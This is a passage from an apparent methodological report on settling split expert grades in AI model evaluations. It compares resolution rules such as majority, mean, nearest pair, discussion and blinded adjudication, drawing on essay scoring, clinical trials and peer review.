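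A proof passed if its verdict was "minor revisions" or better. Some referees asked the editors where the boundaries between the ratings lay. The editors told them to rate a proof with an error or a gap "minor" only if they trusted a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. This probably prevented some split grades by giving the referees a common test. The editors settled the verdicts knowing which AI system had written each proof, which the referees did not know, but they published their reasoning with the referees' reports.

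The table compares eight of these evaluations. "None" means that the published procedure includes no such step.

| Evaluation | First grades per item | Trigger | Who or what settles the grade | What they see | Share reviewed again | Agreement before settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2 to 5 physicians, usually 2 | None | Nothing; all grades stand | Not applicable | None | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
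| Myeloma records | 2 oncologists | Different answers, or one abstention | Senior haematologist | Records, both answers, cited evidence, comments | 29% | Kappa 0.57 to 0.69, by difficulty |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Dataset label and 2 models | Any difference among the three | 2 adjudicators, then a five-label vote | Dataset label, models' reasons and marked passages | 17% of QAGS-C, 6% of SummEval | All three agree on 82.6% and 84.8% |
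| GDPval | 3 experts | None | Averaging into a win rate | Not applicable | None | 70.8%, with half credit for near misses |
| *MKA* | 3 raters | None | Pairwise comparison or majority | Not applicable | None | 99.8% of pairs |
| Petrov and colleagues | 2 judges | None | Mean | Not applicable | None | Judges' notes published |
| OpenAI's IMO claim | 3 former medallists | Not stated | The same three, by consensus | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
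| First Proof | 2 or 3 referees | Every proof | Editorial board | Referees' reports, identity of the AI system | All 39 proofs | Referees' recommendations published |

### When the rule changes the ranking

An invented example shows how much can depend on the rule. Three experts pass or fail 100 answers from each of two models:

| Experts who passed the answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 51 |
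| Two | 6 | 24 |
| One | 24 | 6 |
| None | 10 | 19 |

An answer passes under strict unanimity only if all three experts pass it, and under majority rule if at least two do. The mean gives an answer two-thirds of a point if two experts pass it and one-third if only one does. Model A's mean score is therefore 60 + 4 + 8 = 72, and Model B's is 51 + 16 + 2 = 69.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
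|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity | 60 | 51 | A |
| Majority | 66 | 75 | B |
| Mean | 72 | 69 | A |

The models swap ranks because 24 of B's 30 split answers pass by 2–1, while 24 of A's 30 fail by 2–1. Majority voting gives full credit to the first group and none to the second, whereas the other two rules treat the groups more alike. Agreement figures would not show this difference, since the experts split on the same number of answers from each model.

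The unanimous grades are enough to show whether the rule for split grades could affect a ranking. Model A scores 60 if none of its split answers count and 90 if they all do, while Model B's range runs from 51 to 81. The ranges overlap, so the rule may decide the ranking. If B's range had stopped below 60, no rule that kept the unanimous grades could have put B ahead. The width of the range equals the percentage of grades that are split, so it would be about 0.3 points at *MKA*'s rate of disagreement and 22.5 points at HealthBench's.

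Published evaluations use unanimity, majority votes and means. The version of SummEval that Atasoy and colleagues used requires unanimity, counting a summary as free of hallucination only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency. QAGS-C takes a majority vote on each sentence and then requires every sentence to pass. GDPval's win rate is a mean. Unanimity suits a safety check in which one expert's objection should be enough to fail an answer, but it makes scores fall as the panel grows, because each added expert might object.

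Atasoy and colleagues found that settling split grades changed the gap between two closely matched models. GPT-5 Mini's lead over Gemini on SummEval fell from 1.8 percentage points under the original labels to 0.3 under the new ones. On QAGS-C, Gemini's lead grew from 1.7 points to 6.0. The SummEval figures are less certain because the researchers assumed that the 142 disputed summaries they did not adjudicate would have turned out like the 100 they did adjudicate.

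### What reports commonly omit

Reports often state how many experts graded each item but not what happened when they disagreed. If a report mentions only "three independent graders", the final grade could be a majority vote, a mean or the result of discussion. OpenAI's announcement does say that the medallists' final grades were set by consensus, but it doesn't say on how many proofs their first grades differed, so readers can't tell whether the consensus confirmed the first grades or replaced them.

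Even when reports include agreement figures, it can be hard to tell which items they cover. In the myeloma study, the oncologists agreed directly on 65% of all 500 questions. The agreement rates published alongside kappa average about 76%, but they cover only 443 questions, presumably because they exclude abstentions. A reader who saw only the second figure would overestimate how often the oncologists agreed. Reports also measure agreement in different ways. GDPval's 70.8% includes half credit, while HealthBench's 77.5% counts only unanimous cases, so the two can't be compared directly.

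Evaluations should also report the items they drop, because excluding questions that experts could not settle usually makes an evaluation easier than the work it represents. The myeloma study reports that it excluded 6.2% of its questions and gives the reason for each exclusion. *AcuityBench* keeps its disputed cases available for separate analysis.

Reports seldom give models' scores under more than one rule for resolving split grades, although this takes little work once the evaluator has stored the individual grades. HealthBench and First Proof publish their experts' individual judgements, so outsiders can try other rules.

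## How does a third reader settle a split score?

A third reader grades the disputed item from scratch, and a fixed rule then turns the grades into one final score. Essay and speaking tests have long worked this way because each student needs a single result. The rule can matter as much as the third reader's opinion, and some rules make the graders appear to agree far more than they did.

### Applying the rules to grades of 2 and 4

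Suppose a third physician has graded the fever answer, which the first two gave a 4 and a 2. The evaluator could average all three grades, a rule testing researchers call parity. She could instead average the two closest grades and discard the other, which researchers call tertium quid, though "nearest pair" describes it better. Or the third reader could be an expert whose grade replaces the first two.

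| Rule | Third grade is 4 | Third grade is 3 | Third grade is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all three | 3.33 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Nearest pair | 4 | 2.5 or 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Expert replaces both | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A third grade of 3 is equally close to both original grades, so the nearest-pair rule needs a tie-breaker. Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, describes a university that averaged all three scores if the third was within one point of both others, which would give the fever answer a 3. This doesn't cover every tie, since on the university's scale of 0 to 4, a third score of 2 is two points from both a 0 and a 4. An exam board might instead break ties by taking the higher pair, to give the student the benefit of the doubt, while safety evaluators might take the lower pair.

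If the pass mark is 3.5 and the third grade is 4, the fever answer fails when the evaluator averages all three grades but passes under the other two rules. In *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000) applied four common resolution methods, drawn from a national survey of testing agencies, to real essay scores. The choice of method affected how reliable the scores appeared and could change the percentage of papers that passed.

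The first two graders can also discuss the item and agree on a grade instead of using a formula. *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* notes that discussion is popular where resources are limited, because it doesn't require a third rater. In the advice benchmark *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, the two raters scored all 4,134 responses. They discussed only scores that differed by more than one point, but they tracked one-point gaps for signs of systematic bias.

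In some chatbot evaluations, graders discuss their disagreements first, and another expert decides only if discussion fails. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, three ophthalmology researchers graded 150 answers to patients' questions about vision loss. If their grades on any dimension spanned two points or more, they met online and compared the answer with a standard one. A fourth expert settled any disagreement that remained. For smaller gaps, the final grade was the mean of the three. *Evaluating large language models in patient education on facial plastic surgery*, a protocol for a similar evaluation, has ten surgeons grade each answer and an eleventh make the binding decision if discussion fails.

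### Which rule gives the most accurate grade?

How best to settle a split score depends on why the first two graders disagreed. The nearest-pair rule works well if one physician gave a 2 because they missed the warning in the last line. A third reader who reads to the end gives a 4, the rule discards the 2, and the final grade is 4. If all three scores were averaged, the mistake would lower the grade to 3.33.

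The nearest-pair rule does much worse when the graders only make ordinary random errors. Suppose each grader's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the errors are independent, and the first two grades differ by two points. Treating grades as continuous, the typical error in the final grade (its root-mean-square error) is:

| Rule | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
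| Average all three | 0.58 |
| Average the first two, with no third reader | 0.71 |
| Nearest pair | 0.89 |
| Third reader replaces both, and is no more accurate than they are | 1.00 |

Under these assumptions, an evaluator who pays for a third reading and averages the nearest pair gets a less accurate grade than if she had averaged the first two. When two grades are far apart, one is probably too high and the other too low, so averaging them partly cancels their errors. The nearest-pair rule discards one of those grades, so their errors no longer cancel.

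Replacing both grades makes sense if the expert is much better than the first two graders. When all errors are random, her grade is more accurate than the average of all three only if her errors are less than half as large as theirs. The eleventh surgeon would need random errors less than a third as large as one colleague's to beat the mean of ten independent grades, because that mean is already quite precise. The case for replacing the grades is stronger if the first graders share a bias that the expert doesn't have, since averaging would preserve it.

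None of the rules deals well with an ambiguous rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the answer with the missing section number received scores of 1, 7 and 8. Averaging gives 5.33 and the nearest pair gives 7.5, but neither settles how examiners should treat the omission. If the first two scores had been 1 and 7, the candidate's mark under the nearest-pair rule would have depended on which third examiner was free. It would have been 7.5 if that examiner gave an 8, and 1 if that examiner gave a 1.

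### Discussion compared with expert scores

The effect of discussion on accuracy is harder to predict, so the best evidence comes from comparing discussed scores with an outside standard. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) describes a 2005 essay-scoring study by Johnson, Penny, Gordon and two colleagues. They compared both the scores that raters had settled by discussion and the averages of independent ratings with the scores of a validation committee of expert raters.

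Discussion and averaging produced scores almost equally close to the committee's when raters gave each essay one overall score. When raters scored features separately, the two methods were about equally close on style, conventions and sentence formation. Discussion was slightly closer on content and organisation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaged scores did not correlate better with the committee's scores than discussed scores did on any measure.

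Johnson and his colleagues also checked whether one rater tended to dominate the discussion. The discussed score matched one rater's original score more often than the other's, but the difference was again not statistically significant. When one rater prevailed, the discussed scores still correlated at 0.86 with the committee's, and the researchers concluded that dominance had little influence on accuracy.

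That conclusion may be too generous. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it could have been perfect even if every discussed score had been a point too high. The committee's scores were also themselves expert judgements. Still, this study offers little evidence that discussion gives much more accurate grades than averaging.

### How the nearest-pair rule inflates agreement

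Suppose two graders toss coins to decide whether chatbot answers pass. They agree half the time. When they differ, a third grader tosses another coin, and the evaluator keeps the two grades that match. Two of any three pass/fail grades must match, so the grades the evaluator keeps agree on every item. Measured agreement rises from 50% to 100%, but the final grades are still right only half the time.

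Similarly, on a scale from 1 to 5, two graders who choose their scores at random, with each score equally likely, will be within one point of each other on 52% of items. If a third grader scores the other 48% at random and the nearest-pair rule keeps the two closest scores, the kept scores will be within one point of each other on about 95% of all items. The exceptions are items scored 1, 3 and 5, the only three scores on this scale that are all at least two points apart.

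Szafran found this problem in real data. At the university he describes, two faculty members scored each of 113 student assignments on five dimensions of writing. A third rater scored any dimension on which they differed by more than one point, and the university then applied the nearest-pair rule. It replaced the outlying scores before calculating reliability. Its measure of reliability was an intra-class correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between assignments rather than from disagreement between raters.

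Szafran recalculated reliability from the first two raters' scores. For the audience and purpose dimension, it was 0.09, compared with the reported 0.69. He did the same for a second panel, which had scored 132 other assignments with the same rubric.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assignments needing a third rater, by dimension | 11% to 16% | 4% to 6% |
| Average reliability of the original scores | 0.31 | 0.75 |
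| Average reliability after replacing outlying scores | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The first panel's reliability more than doubled even though a third rater scored at most 16% of the assignments on any dimension. The rule removes the widest gaps, and the intra-class correlation depends on squared differences, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The inflation was much smaller for the second panel, which had fewer wide gaps to remove.

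As a further check, Szafran generated 113 pairs of random scores with the same mean and spread as the first panel's. Whenever a pair differed by more than one point, he added a third random score and discarded the outlier. Over ten runs, the random scores had an average reliability of 0.64, only slightly below the 0.67 the university had reported for its trained faculty members.

The figures from before replacement show a large difference between the panels, little of which appears in the published figures. Both panels had about four hours of training. Members of the second recalled that some colleagues had defended their practice scores forcefully, which led to a productive discussion of the criteria. Szafran thinks this may explain the second panel's better reliability, though he could not test it. If he is right, the first panel needed more training, but the published figures gave the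 university little reason to provide it.

### Measuring reliability when only some items have a third grade

Evaluators should calculate agreement from the first two graders' original scores on every item they both graded, including those that later went to a third reader. Szafran recommends reporting this figure whenever a third reader settles disagreements. The ophthalmology evaluation measured agreement this way, from its three original ratings, and used the settled grades only for its other analyses.

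The third reader's grades do not provide a further check on the first two graders, because she grades only the items on which those two disagreed. On a split pass/fail item, she must agree with one grader and contradict the other, so her average agreement with them is exactly 50%, whether she grades expertly or at random.

To measure agreement among three graders, an evaluator needs grades from all three on items chosen without regard to whether the first two agreed. Szafran suggests having three raters score everything if time and money allow. A cheaper option is to have all three score a random sample. Livingston (2003), in *An Interesting Problem in the Estimation of Scoring Reliability*, gives a method for estimating reliability when a random subset of responses to each exercise received an independent second rating. Unlike selection based on disagreement, random selection makes the double-graded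 responses representative of the rest.

The original agreement figure doesn't measure the reliability of the final grades, which may be higher. For two equally reliable graders with independent errors, the standard formula is:

reliability of the mean = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader's scores. If r is 0.50, the mean of two grades has a reliability of about 0.67. No such simple formula applies after nearest-pair resolution. An evaluator could instead estimate reliability by having separate graders repeat the whole procedure on a sample of items, as the radiology study did with its two panels, and comparing the final grades.

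Grading only some items twice also creates a fairness problem. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* points out that if a testing programme double-scores only some students' responses, resolving discrepancies gives those students a chance of correction that the others don't get, which the scoring company regards as a departure from uniform treatment. Double-grading a random sample of AI outputs wouldn't systematically favour one model over another, but some reference grades would be better checked than others, so the records should show which were graded twice.

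### Suspect scores that don't trigger a third reading

A third reader sees only the items that the trigger selects. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, examined what such a rule missed in the April 1997 scoring session of the Test of Spoken English, an exam for people who speak English as an additional language. The test used a third rater to settle discrepancies. Myford and Wolfe analysed the ratings with FACETS, a program that estimates how severe each rater is and how difficult each task is, as well as how able each speaker is. Its basic model has this form:

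log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − difficulty of step k

The program uses these estimates to predict each rating. Fit analysis then identifies sets of ratings that differ from the predictions by more than ordinary variation would explain. Suppose a severe rater usually scores a point and a half below a lenient colleague, but both give a speaker a 4. The third-rating rule doesn't apply because the scores match, yet the match is surprising. One of the raters may have been distracted or may have confused this speaker with another.

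Myford and Wolfe concluded that a third-rating rule was useful but not sufficient for quality control, because it could miss other anomalous ratings. They recommended using fit analysis to flag suspect rating profiles for expert review before releasing the scores. A flag doesn't prove that a rater made a mistake, since a speaker who is excellent on one task and poor on another can also produce a strange profile.

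Resolving a discrepancy can even make a student's pattern of scores fit the model less well. The slides *Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments* give an example in which two raters disagreed on every domain but one, yet the overall pattern was close to the model's predictions. After resolution, the raters agreed on every domain, but the pattern no longer fitted. The effect depends on the resolution rule. *Exploring the Impacts of Different Score Resolution Procedures on Person Fit* (Wind and Walker, 2020) compared parity, the nearest-pair rule, a testing programme's own method and unresolved scores on two writing assessments, and found substantial differences in how well students' score patterns fitted the model.

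### Third readers and long AI outputs

The arithmetic of the rules and the inflation of agreement apply to any graded item, but the essay evidence about accuracy applies less well to long AI outputs. A rater can usually score an essay's organisation or style from the text alone, while an expert grading a 30-page technical report may have to check sources, rerun calculations and notice what is missing. Two competent experts might check different parts.

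The nearest-pair rule is risky when only one grader has found a serious error. Suppose one physician gives an AI-written treatment plan a 4, and another gives it a 2 because she has found a dangerous dose on page 12. A third physician checks other pages, finds nothing wrong and also gives it a 4. The rule then gives a final grade of 4 and discards the only grade that took the error into account. Averaging all three grades would lower the result to 3.33, but the right response is to check the dose, because the number of graders who missed an error doesn't affect whether it is real.

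Asking the third reader to settle specific disputes may therefore work better than asking her for another overall grade. The university's third raters scored only the dimensions on which the first two had differed by more than a point. In an AI evaluation, the third reader could similarly check only whether the dose is correct. This takes less time than reading the whole plan, but gives her less chance to find errors that both earlier graders missed. It also reveals where they disagreed, even if she doesn't see their scores.

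The third reader also needs the right expertise. Essay programmes can train a pool of raters on one rubric and call on any of them for a third reading. But a disagreement over a drug interaction may need a pharmacologist, because another general physician could repeat an earlier grader's mistake.

Fit analysis would probably need adjusting too. The model in the Test of Spoken English study gives each speaker a single level of ability. A language model might write an excellent legal argument but get a simple date calculation wrong, so uneven scores are weaker evidence of a grading mistake than they would be for a speaker. Estimating ability separately for each kind of task would avoid some false alarms, but it would need more graded outputs and enough overlap between graders to distinguish a harsh grader from a difficult set of tasks.

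## What have clinical trials learned from blinded adjudication committees?

Expert committees in clinical trials often reclassify individual patients' outcomes but rarely change the trial's conclusion about the treatment. They seem to matter most when the people who first recorded the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. For AI evaluations, this is a reason to hide from graders which model wrote an answer before paying for a senior reviewer.

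### How a committee works

Suppose a patient in a trial of a heart-failure drug is hospitalized with shortness of breath. The local doctor has to decide whether the admission was caused by heart failure, which would count as an event in the trial, or by something else, such as pneumonia. Doctors at different hospitals won't all judge such cases the same way, so many trials have a central committee of specialists make the final classification.

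When a hospital reports a possible event, trial staff put the patient's notes and test results into a dossier and remove anything that reveals the treatment. Two committee members then classify the event independently, using a charter that defines each kind of event. If they agree, their classification stands. The seven trials in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) worked this way, and when the two members disagreed, the committee discussed the case and the chair broke any tie.

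Other trials use a third reader. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) examines MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of a procedure for treating blocked brain arteries after a stroke. A research nurse telephoned all 500 patients, or someone close to them, after 90 days and scored their disability from 0 to 6. Nobody had told the nurse who had received the procedure, but patients could reveal it. Two neurologists then scored each patient from the nurse's written report, with any mention of the treatment masked. They disagreed on 15% of patients, and a third neurologist gave those patients a final score.

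"Blinded" in this literature means that the committee doesn't know which treatment the patient received. Blinded adjudicators may still see earlier grades, and MR CLEAN's third neurologist saw all of them.

### How grading errors shrink a real difference

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, used formulas and simulations to study how misclassification affects a trial's result. The formulas also apply to pass/fail grades of AI outputs. Let φ, the false-positive rate, be the share of bad answers that graders wrongly pass, and let θ, the false-negative rate, be the share of good answers that they wrongly fail. If a model deserves to pass a share p of the time, then:

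graded pass rate = p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)φ = φ + p(1 − φ − θ)

If graders make these errors at the same rates for two models, φ cancels when we subtract one pass rate from the other:

graded difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ)

Suppose Model A should pass 80% of the time and Model B 60%. If graders wrongly fail 15% of good outputs and wrongly pass 15% of bad ones, A scores 71% and B scores 57%, so the 20-point gap appears as 14 points. If both error rates were 5%, it would appear as 18 points.

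On average, equal error rates shrink a gap between models without reversing it, as long as φ and θ add up to less than 1, and they don't create a gap if the models are equally good. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so the evaluation loses power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. The models' individual scores can also be misleading. Model A loses 9 points and Model B only 3, so a developer who required an 80% pass rate would reject A even though the ranking is right.

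### Adding independent assessors

Suppose three graders each wrongly pass 10% of bad answers, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The final grade is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the false-negative rate falls by the same amount, the 20-point gap is measured as 18.9 points instead of 16. The third grader needs to read only the answers on which the first two disagree, since her vote can't change the result when they agree.

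Most of this gain disappears if the assessors make the same mistakes. Kahan and colleagues simulated trials with 1,000 patients that would have had 80% power with perfect classification. Each assessor misclassified 20% of events and 20% of non-events. Going from one assessor to three raised power from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between assessors was 0.10, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was 0.90. Larger panels also brought diminishing returns. At a correlation of 0.10, going from five assessors to seven added only 3.7 percentage points.

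Kahan and colleagues treat this correlation as equivalent to kappa. They note that published kappas tend to exceed 0.50 and conclude that using more than three assessors will rarely help much. That conclusion is doubtful, because graders also agree when they are both right. If two graders each get 20% of items wrong, their errors are independent, and half the items deserve a pass, their kappa is 0.36. A kappa of 0.10 would require their errors to coincide less often than chance, so the simulations only make sense if the correlation is between the assessors' errors. An evaluator can't conclude from a high kappa alone that extra graders would be a waste of money.

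In clinical trials, local doctors know the patient's history, but this can mislead them. In trials for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, they tend to rate the disease on video as more severe than central specialists do, perhaps because they know how ill the patient feels. Kahan and colleagues simulated a case in which local doctors missed fewer events but specialists raised fewer false alarms. A panel of one local doctor and two specialists gave the trial the most statistical power. AI evaluators who don't know whether general physicians or specialists grade better could also use a mixed panel.

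### Rechecking only suspected events

Many trials save money by having the committee review only the events that sites report. An AI evaluation does something similar if junior graders screen answers for dangerous advice and a senior physician reviews only those they flag. An answer then counts as dangerous only if both the junior grader and the physician say so.

In this example, a false positive is a safe answer that a grader calls dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous answer that a grader calls safe. Using J for the junior grader and S for the senior physician, and assuming independent errors, the rates for the whole procedure are:

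false-positive rate = φJ × φS

false-negative rate = θJ + (1 − θJ)θS = θJ + θS − θJθS

Both graders have to be wrong to condemn a safe answer, but either one can let a dangerous answer through. Compared with having the senior physician review everything, screening lowers the false-positive rate by φS(1 − φJ) and raises the false-negative rate by θJ(1 − θS). The graded difference between two models depends only on the sum of the two rates, so screening does no harm to the comparison only if:

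φS(1 − φJ) ≥ θJ(1 − θS)

Suppose the senior physician makes each kind of error 5% of the time, and the junior grader wrongly flags 10% of safe answers. Screening is then acceptable only if the junior grader misses at most 4.7% of dangerous answers, slightly fewer than the senior physician misses. If the junior grader misses 20%, the whole procedure misses 24%. A true 20-point difference between two models then appears as 15.1 points, compared with 18 if the senior physician reviews every answer.

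Kahan and colleagues consider it contradictory to trust sites when they say an event didn't happen but not when they say it did. They recommend that sites refer every case they can't definitely rule out. Under the same rule, junior graders would send the senior physician any answer that might be dangerous. This matters more in a safety evaluation than the formula implies, because the formula weights both errors equally, and missing dangerous advice usually does more harm than a false alarm.

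### Independent votes and group discussion

Committee members can vote independently or discuss each case before voting. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it may also make the members' errors more alike, for example if everyone follows a dominant colleague. Kahan and colleagues simulated three assessors with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.50 when they voted independently. They assumed that discussion raised or lowered the error rates by up to two percentage points and raised the correlation by up to 0.40.

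Discussion increased power when it lowered the error rates, although a very large rise in correlation could outweigh a small drop in those rates. Independent voting worked better when discussion raised the error rates, or when it left them unchanged and raised the correlation.

These effects are small in a calculation using the same kind of statistical model. Three independent assessors reach a wrong majority verdict about 18.4% of the time. If discussion lowers each assessor's error rate to 19% but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong about 18.9% of the time. If it lowers the error rate to 18%, the majority is wrong just under 18% of the time. Both calculations assume that discussion lowers error rates, and testing that assumption takes experiments with real groups.

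### What committees changed in real trials

Researchers can measure a committee's effect by analysing the same trial twice, once with the sites' classifications and once with the committee's. In 2016, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, which did this for 47 trials with 275,078 patients. The review included only trials with subjective yes/no outcomes. For each trial, the reviewers divided the treatment's odds ratio based on the sites' assessments by the odds ratio based on the committee's. A ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better in the sites' assessments than in the committee's. The combined ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

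Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies of adjudication and found no stroke trial that would have reached a different result without it. They had written half of the studies themselves, but the other half broadly agreed.

The INTEGRATE cancer trial compared the drug regorafenib with a placebo in patients with advanced stomach or oesophageal cancer. Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues (2022) report in *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* that central reviewers checked whether and when each patient's cancer had progressed. The reviewers disagreed with the trial sites about 8 of 147 participants, and the sites accepted five of the corrections. Central review barely changed the estimated treatment effect.

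The table compares INTEGRATE with MR CLEAN and three trials of stroke-prevention drugs. The effects are hazard ratios, where values below 1 favour the drug, except in MR CLEAN, where an odds ratio above 1 favours the procedure.

| Trial | Cases classified differently | Effect from first classifications | Effect from the committee's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTEGRATE | 5.4% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MR CLEAN | 10.6% | 1.60 | 1.67 |
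| PROGRESS | 10% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| SOCRATES | 9% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| POINT | 9% | 0.76 | 0.75 |

### Why the verdict rarely changes

The formula helps explain these results. If both error rates are 5%, correcting every error turns an 18-point difference into 20 points, and that two-point change is often smaller than the uncertainty from sampling. In MR CLEAN, the nurse made errors about equally often in both groups, and no score was off by more than one point. Godolphin and colleagues describe a simulated trial with 5,000 patients in which assessors would have had to misclassify 64.9% of events at random before the trial missed a significant effect.

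Cheaper sources of data can be good enough for comparing two groups. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data* reports that, in a trial of steroids given before birth, questionnaires combined with administrative records gave estimates of the treatment's effect similar to those based on adjudicated outcomes. Adjudication cost an average of about £2,300 per changed decision in the stroke trials, but it may also lead sites to take more care because they know that someone will check their work.

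But similar results don't prove that either set of classifications is right, because committees often rely on evidence that the sites supply. MR CLEAN's neurologists read the nurse's reports and never spoke to the patients. If the nurse had left out an important difficulty in a patient's daily life, the neurologists would have missed it too.

Committees can also reject real events. In the trials that Wandel and colleagues compared, committees rejected 12% to 38% of the hospital admissions that sites had attributed to heart failure. In one of these trials, PARAGON-HF, the committee rejected 31% of the reported admissions, and an earlier analysis attributed nearly 92% of the rejected cases to inadequate documentation. Among patients whose first reported admission the committee rejected, 26.5% later died, compared with 27.9% of those whose admission it confirmed and 10.7% of those with no reported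 admission. Many of the rejected admissions may therefore have been real heart-failure events, though in patients this ill, a hospital stay for any reason could indicate a higher risk of death.

In PARAGON-HF, the result did depend on the classifications used. It was borderline with the committee's classifications, nominally positive with the sites' reports, and also positive when experts reclassified the admissions under less strict criteria. That doesn't settle whether the drug worked, because a favourable reanalysis after a near miss is weaker evidence than the planned analysis. Novartis also sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the comparison's authors. Still, the case shows that an overly strict charter could hide a small effect. An AI evaluation would run the same risk if its adjudicators dismissed every fault that the first grader had failed to document.

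### Unblinded assessors and subjective outcomes

Errors that favour one treatment group distort trial results much more than random errors do. In simulations based on five stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues found that misclassifying between 1.9% and 6% of participants in favour of one group was enough to make the results with and without adjudication differ.

The same thing can happen when graders know which model they are grading. Suppose 70% of Model A's answers are good, and so are 70% of Model B's. Graders wrongly pass 10% of B's bad answers and wrongly fail 10% of its good ones, so B scores 66%. The graders admire A's developer, so they wrongly pass 20% of A's bad answers and wrongly fail only 5% of its good ones. A scores 72.5%, 6.5 points higher than B.

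*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which some assessors knew the treatment and others judged the same outcome without knowing it. Most outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed. The assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its odds ratio by 36% on average, with a confidence interval from 4% to 57%. Yet the two sets of assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference in results, so a bias like this would be hard to detect from an ordinary agreement figure.

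Cochrane's finding of no average difference between sites and committees is compatible with the large bias that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found. The site assessors were already blinded in 35 of Cochrane's 47 trials, so there was little bias for a committee to correct. In ten others, unblinded sites chose which events the committee would see, and the committee couldn't recover events that the sites failed to report.

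Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a committee reviewed unblinded clinicians' assessments, partly because such committees often know what the clinicians decided. Their comparison therefore better shows what independent blinded assessment can reveal. In Cochrane's two remaining trials, the committee assessed events identified independently of the unblinded sites, and the ratio was 0.76. This also suggests the sites were too optimistic, but with only two trials and a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.12, the result is inconclusive.

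Unblinded assessment doesn't always produce a large bias. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied cancer trials in which doctors and patients knew the treatment. Local doctors' hazard ratios for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) were only about 5% more favourable than central reviewers', and tumour response rates did not differ. However, among reports on trials that had used both kinds of assessor for progression-free survival, only 62% gave both results, and the missing comparisons might have shown a larger bias.

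The type of outcome probably matters too. In two of the stroke trials, sites and committees agreed on the cause of death in about 90% of cases. In another, they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a serious adverse event. Godolphin and colleagues suggest that adjudication is most useful where assessors can't be blinded, and may not be necessary where they can. Judging whether chatbot advice is helpful is probably more like judging what caused an adverse event than classifying a death.

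### Hiding which model wrote the answer

An AI evaluation can apply the same principle by hiding which model wrote each answer. The evaluator can replace model names with random codes, delete phrases in which a model identifies itself, use the same font for every answer and shuffle the order of the answers. The adjudicator needs to be blinded as much as the first graders do, but in First Proof only the referees were. Clinical trials do the opposite and give priority to blinding the committee.

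Removing models' names may not be enough to blind graders, because someone who has read hundreds of chatbot answers may come to recognise one model's headings, stock warnings or typical length. INTEGRATE's researchers similarly worried that side effects such as a rash could reveal who was taking regorafenib. The evaluator could rewrite every chatbot answer in a neutral style, but this might remove a confusing sentence that deserved a lower grade.

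Showing adjudicators less of the answer can help keep them blinded. INTEGRATE's central reviewers worked mainly from scan reports and tumour measurements, so they didn't see the patients' rashes. Likewise, an adjudicator who checks only a disputed dose in a treatment plan sees less of the model's style. This won't work if the graders disagree about the plan's tone or whether it is complete.

Evaluators can also test whether the blinding worked. Van der Ende and colleagues recommend asking assessors to guess the treatment, although MR CLEAN didn't do this. If graders guess which of two models wrote each of 100 answers, with 50 answers from each model, chance will usually produce 40 to 60 correct guesses. A score of 70 would suggest that graders could identify the models. But graders might also guess correctly because they expect one model to be better and attribute the good answers to it,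 so it helps to ask them for their reasons.

Even perfect blinding doesn't guarantee that graders make errors at the same rate for each model. If one model writes more fluently, graders may overlook more of its mistakes even when they don't know which model it is. The formula for the graded difference would then not hold, and the evaluation could favour the more fluent model.

The trial results are also not very reassuring for an evaluation that measures one model against a fixed pass mark, because there is no second model whose equal errors could cancel out the first's. If graders wrongly fail 15% of good outputs and wrongly pass 15% of bad ones, a model that deserves to pass 98% of the time would score about 84%. Random errors that would hardly affect a large trial's verdict could therefore make this model fail.

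## How do anchoring, status and conformity change grades when experts discuss?

Discussion usually brings experts' grades closer together, but the grade they settle on can depend on who takes part. The best evidence comes from peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers and grant applications. Randomised trials suggest that reviewers give extra weight to senior colleagues' views and move towards scores they see from others. But a trial with 1,544 papers found no evidence that the person who opens a discussion influences the result. None of these studies involved AI outputs, but the comparison is fairly close because peer reviewers also weigh the strengths and faults of long documents without an answer key.

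### Four ways a meeting can change a grade

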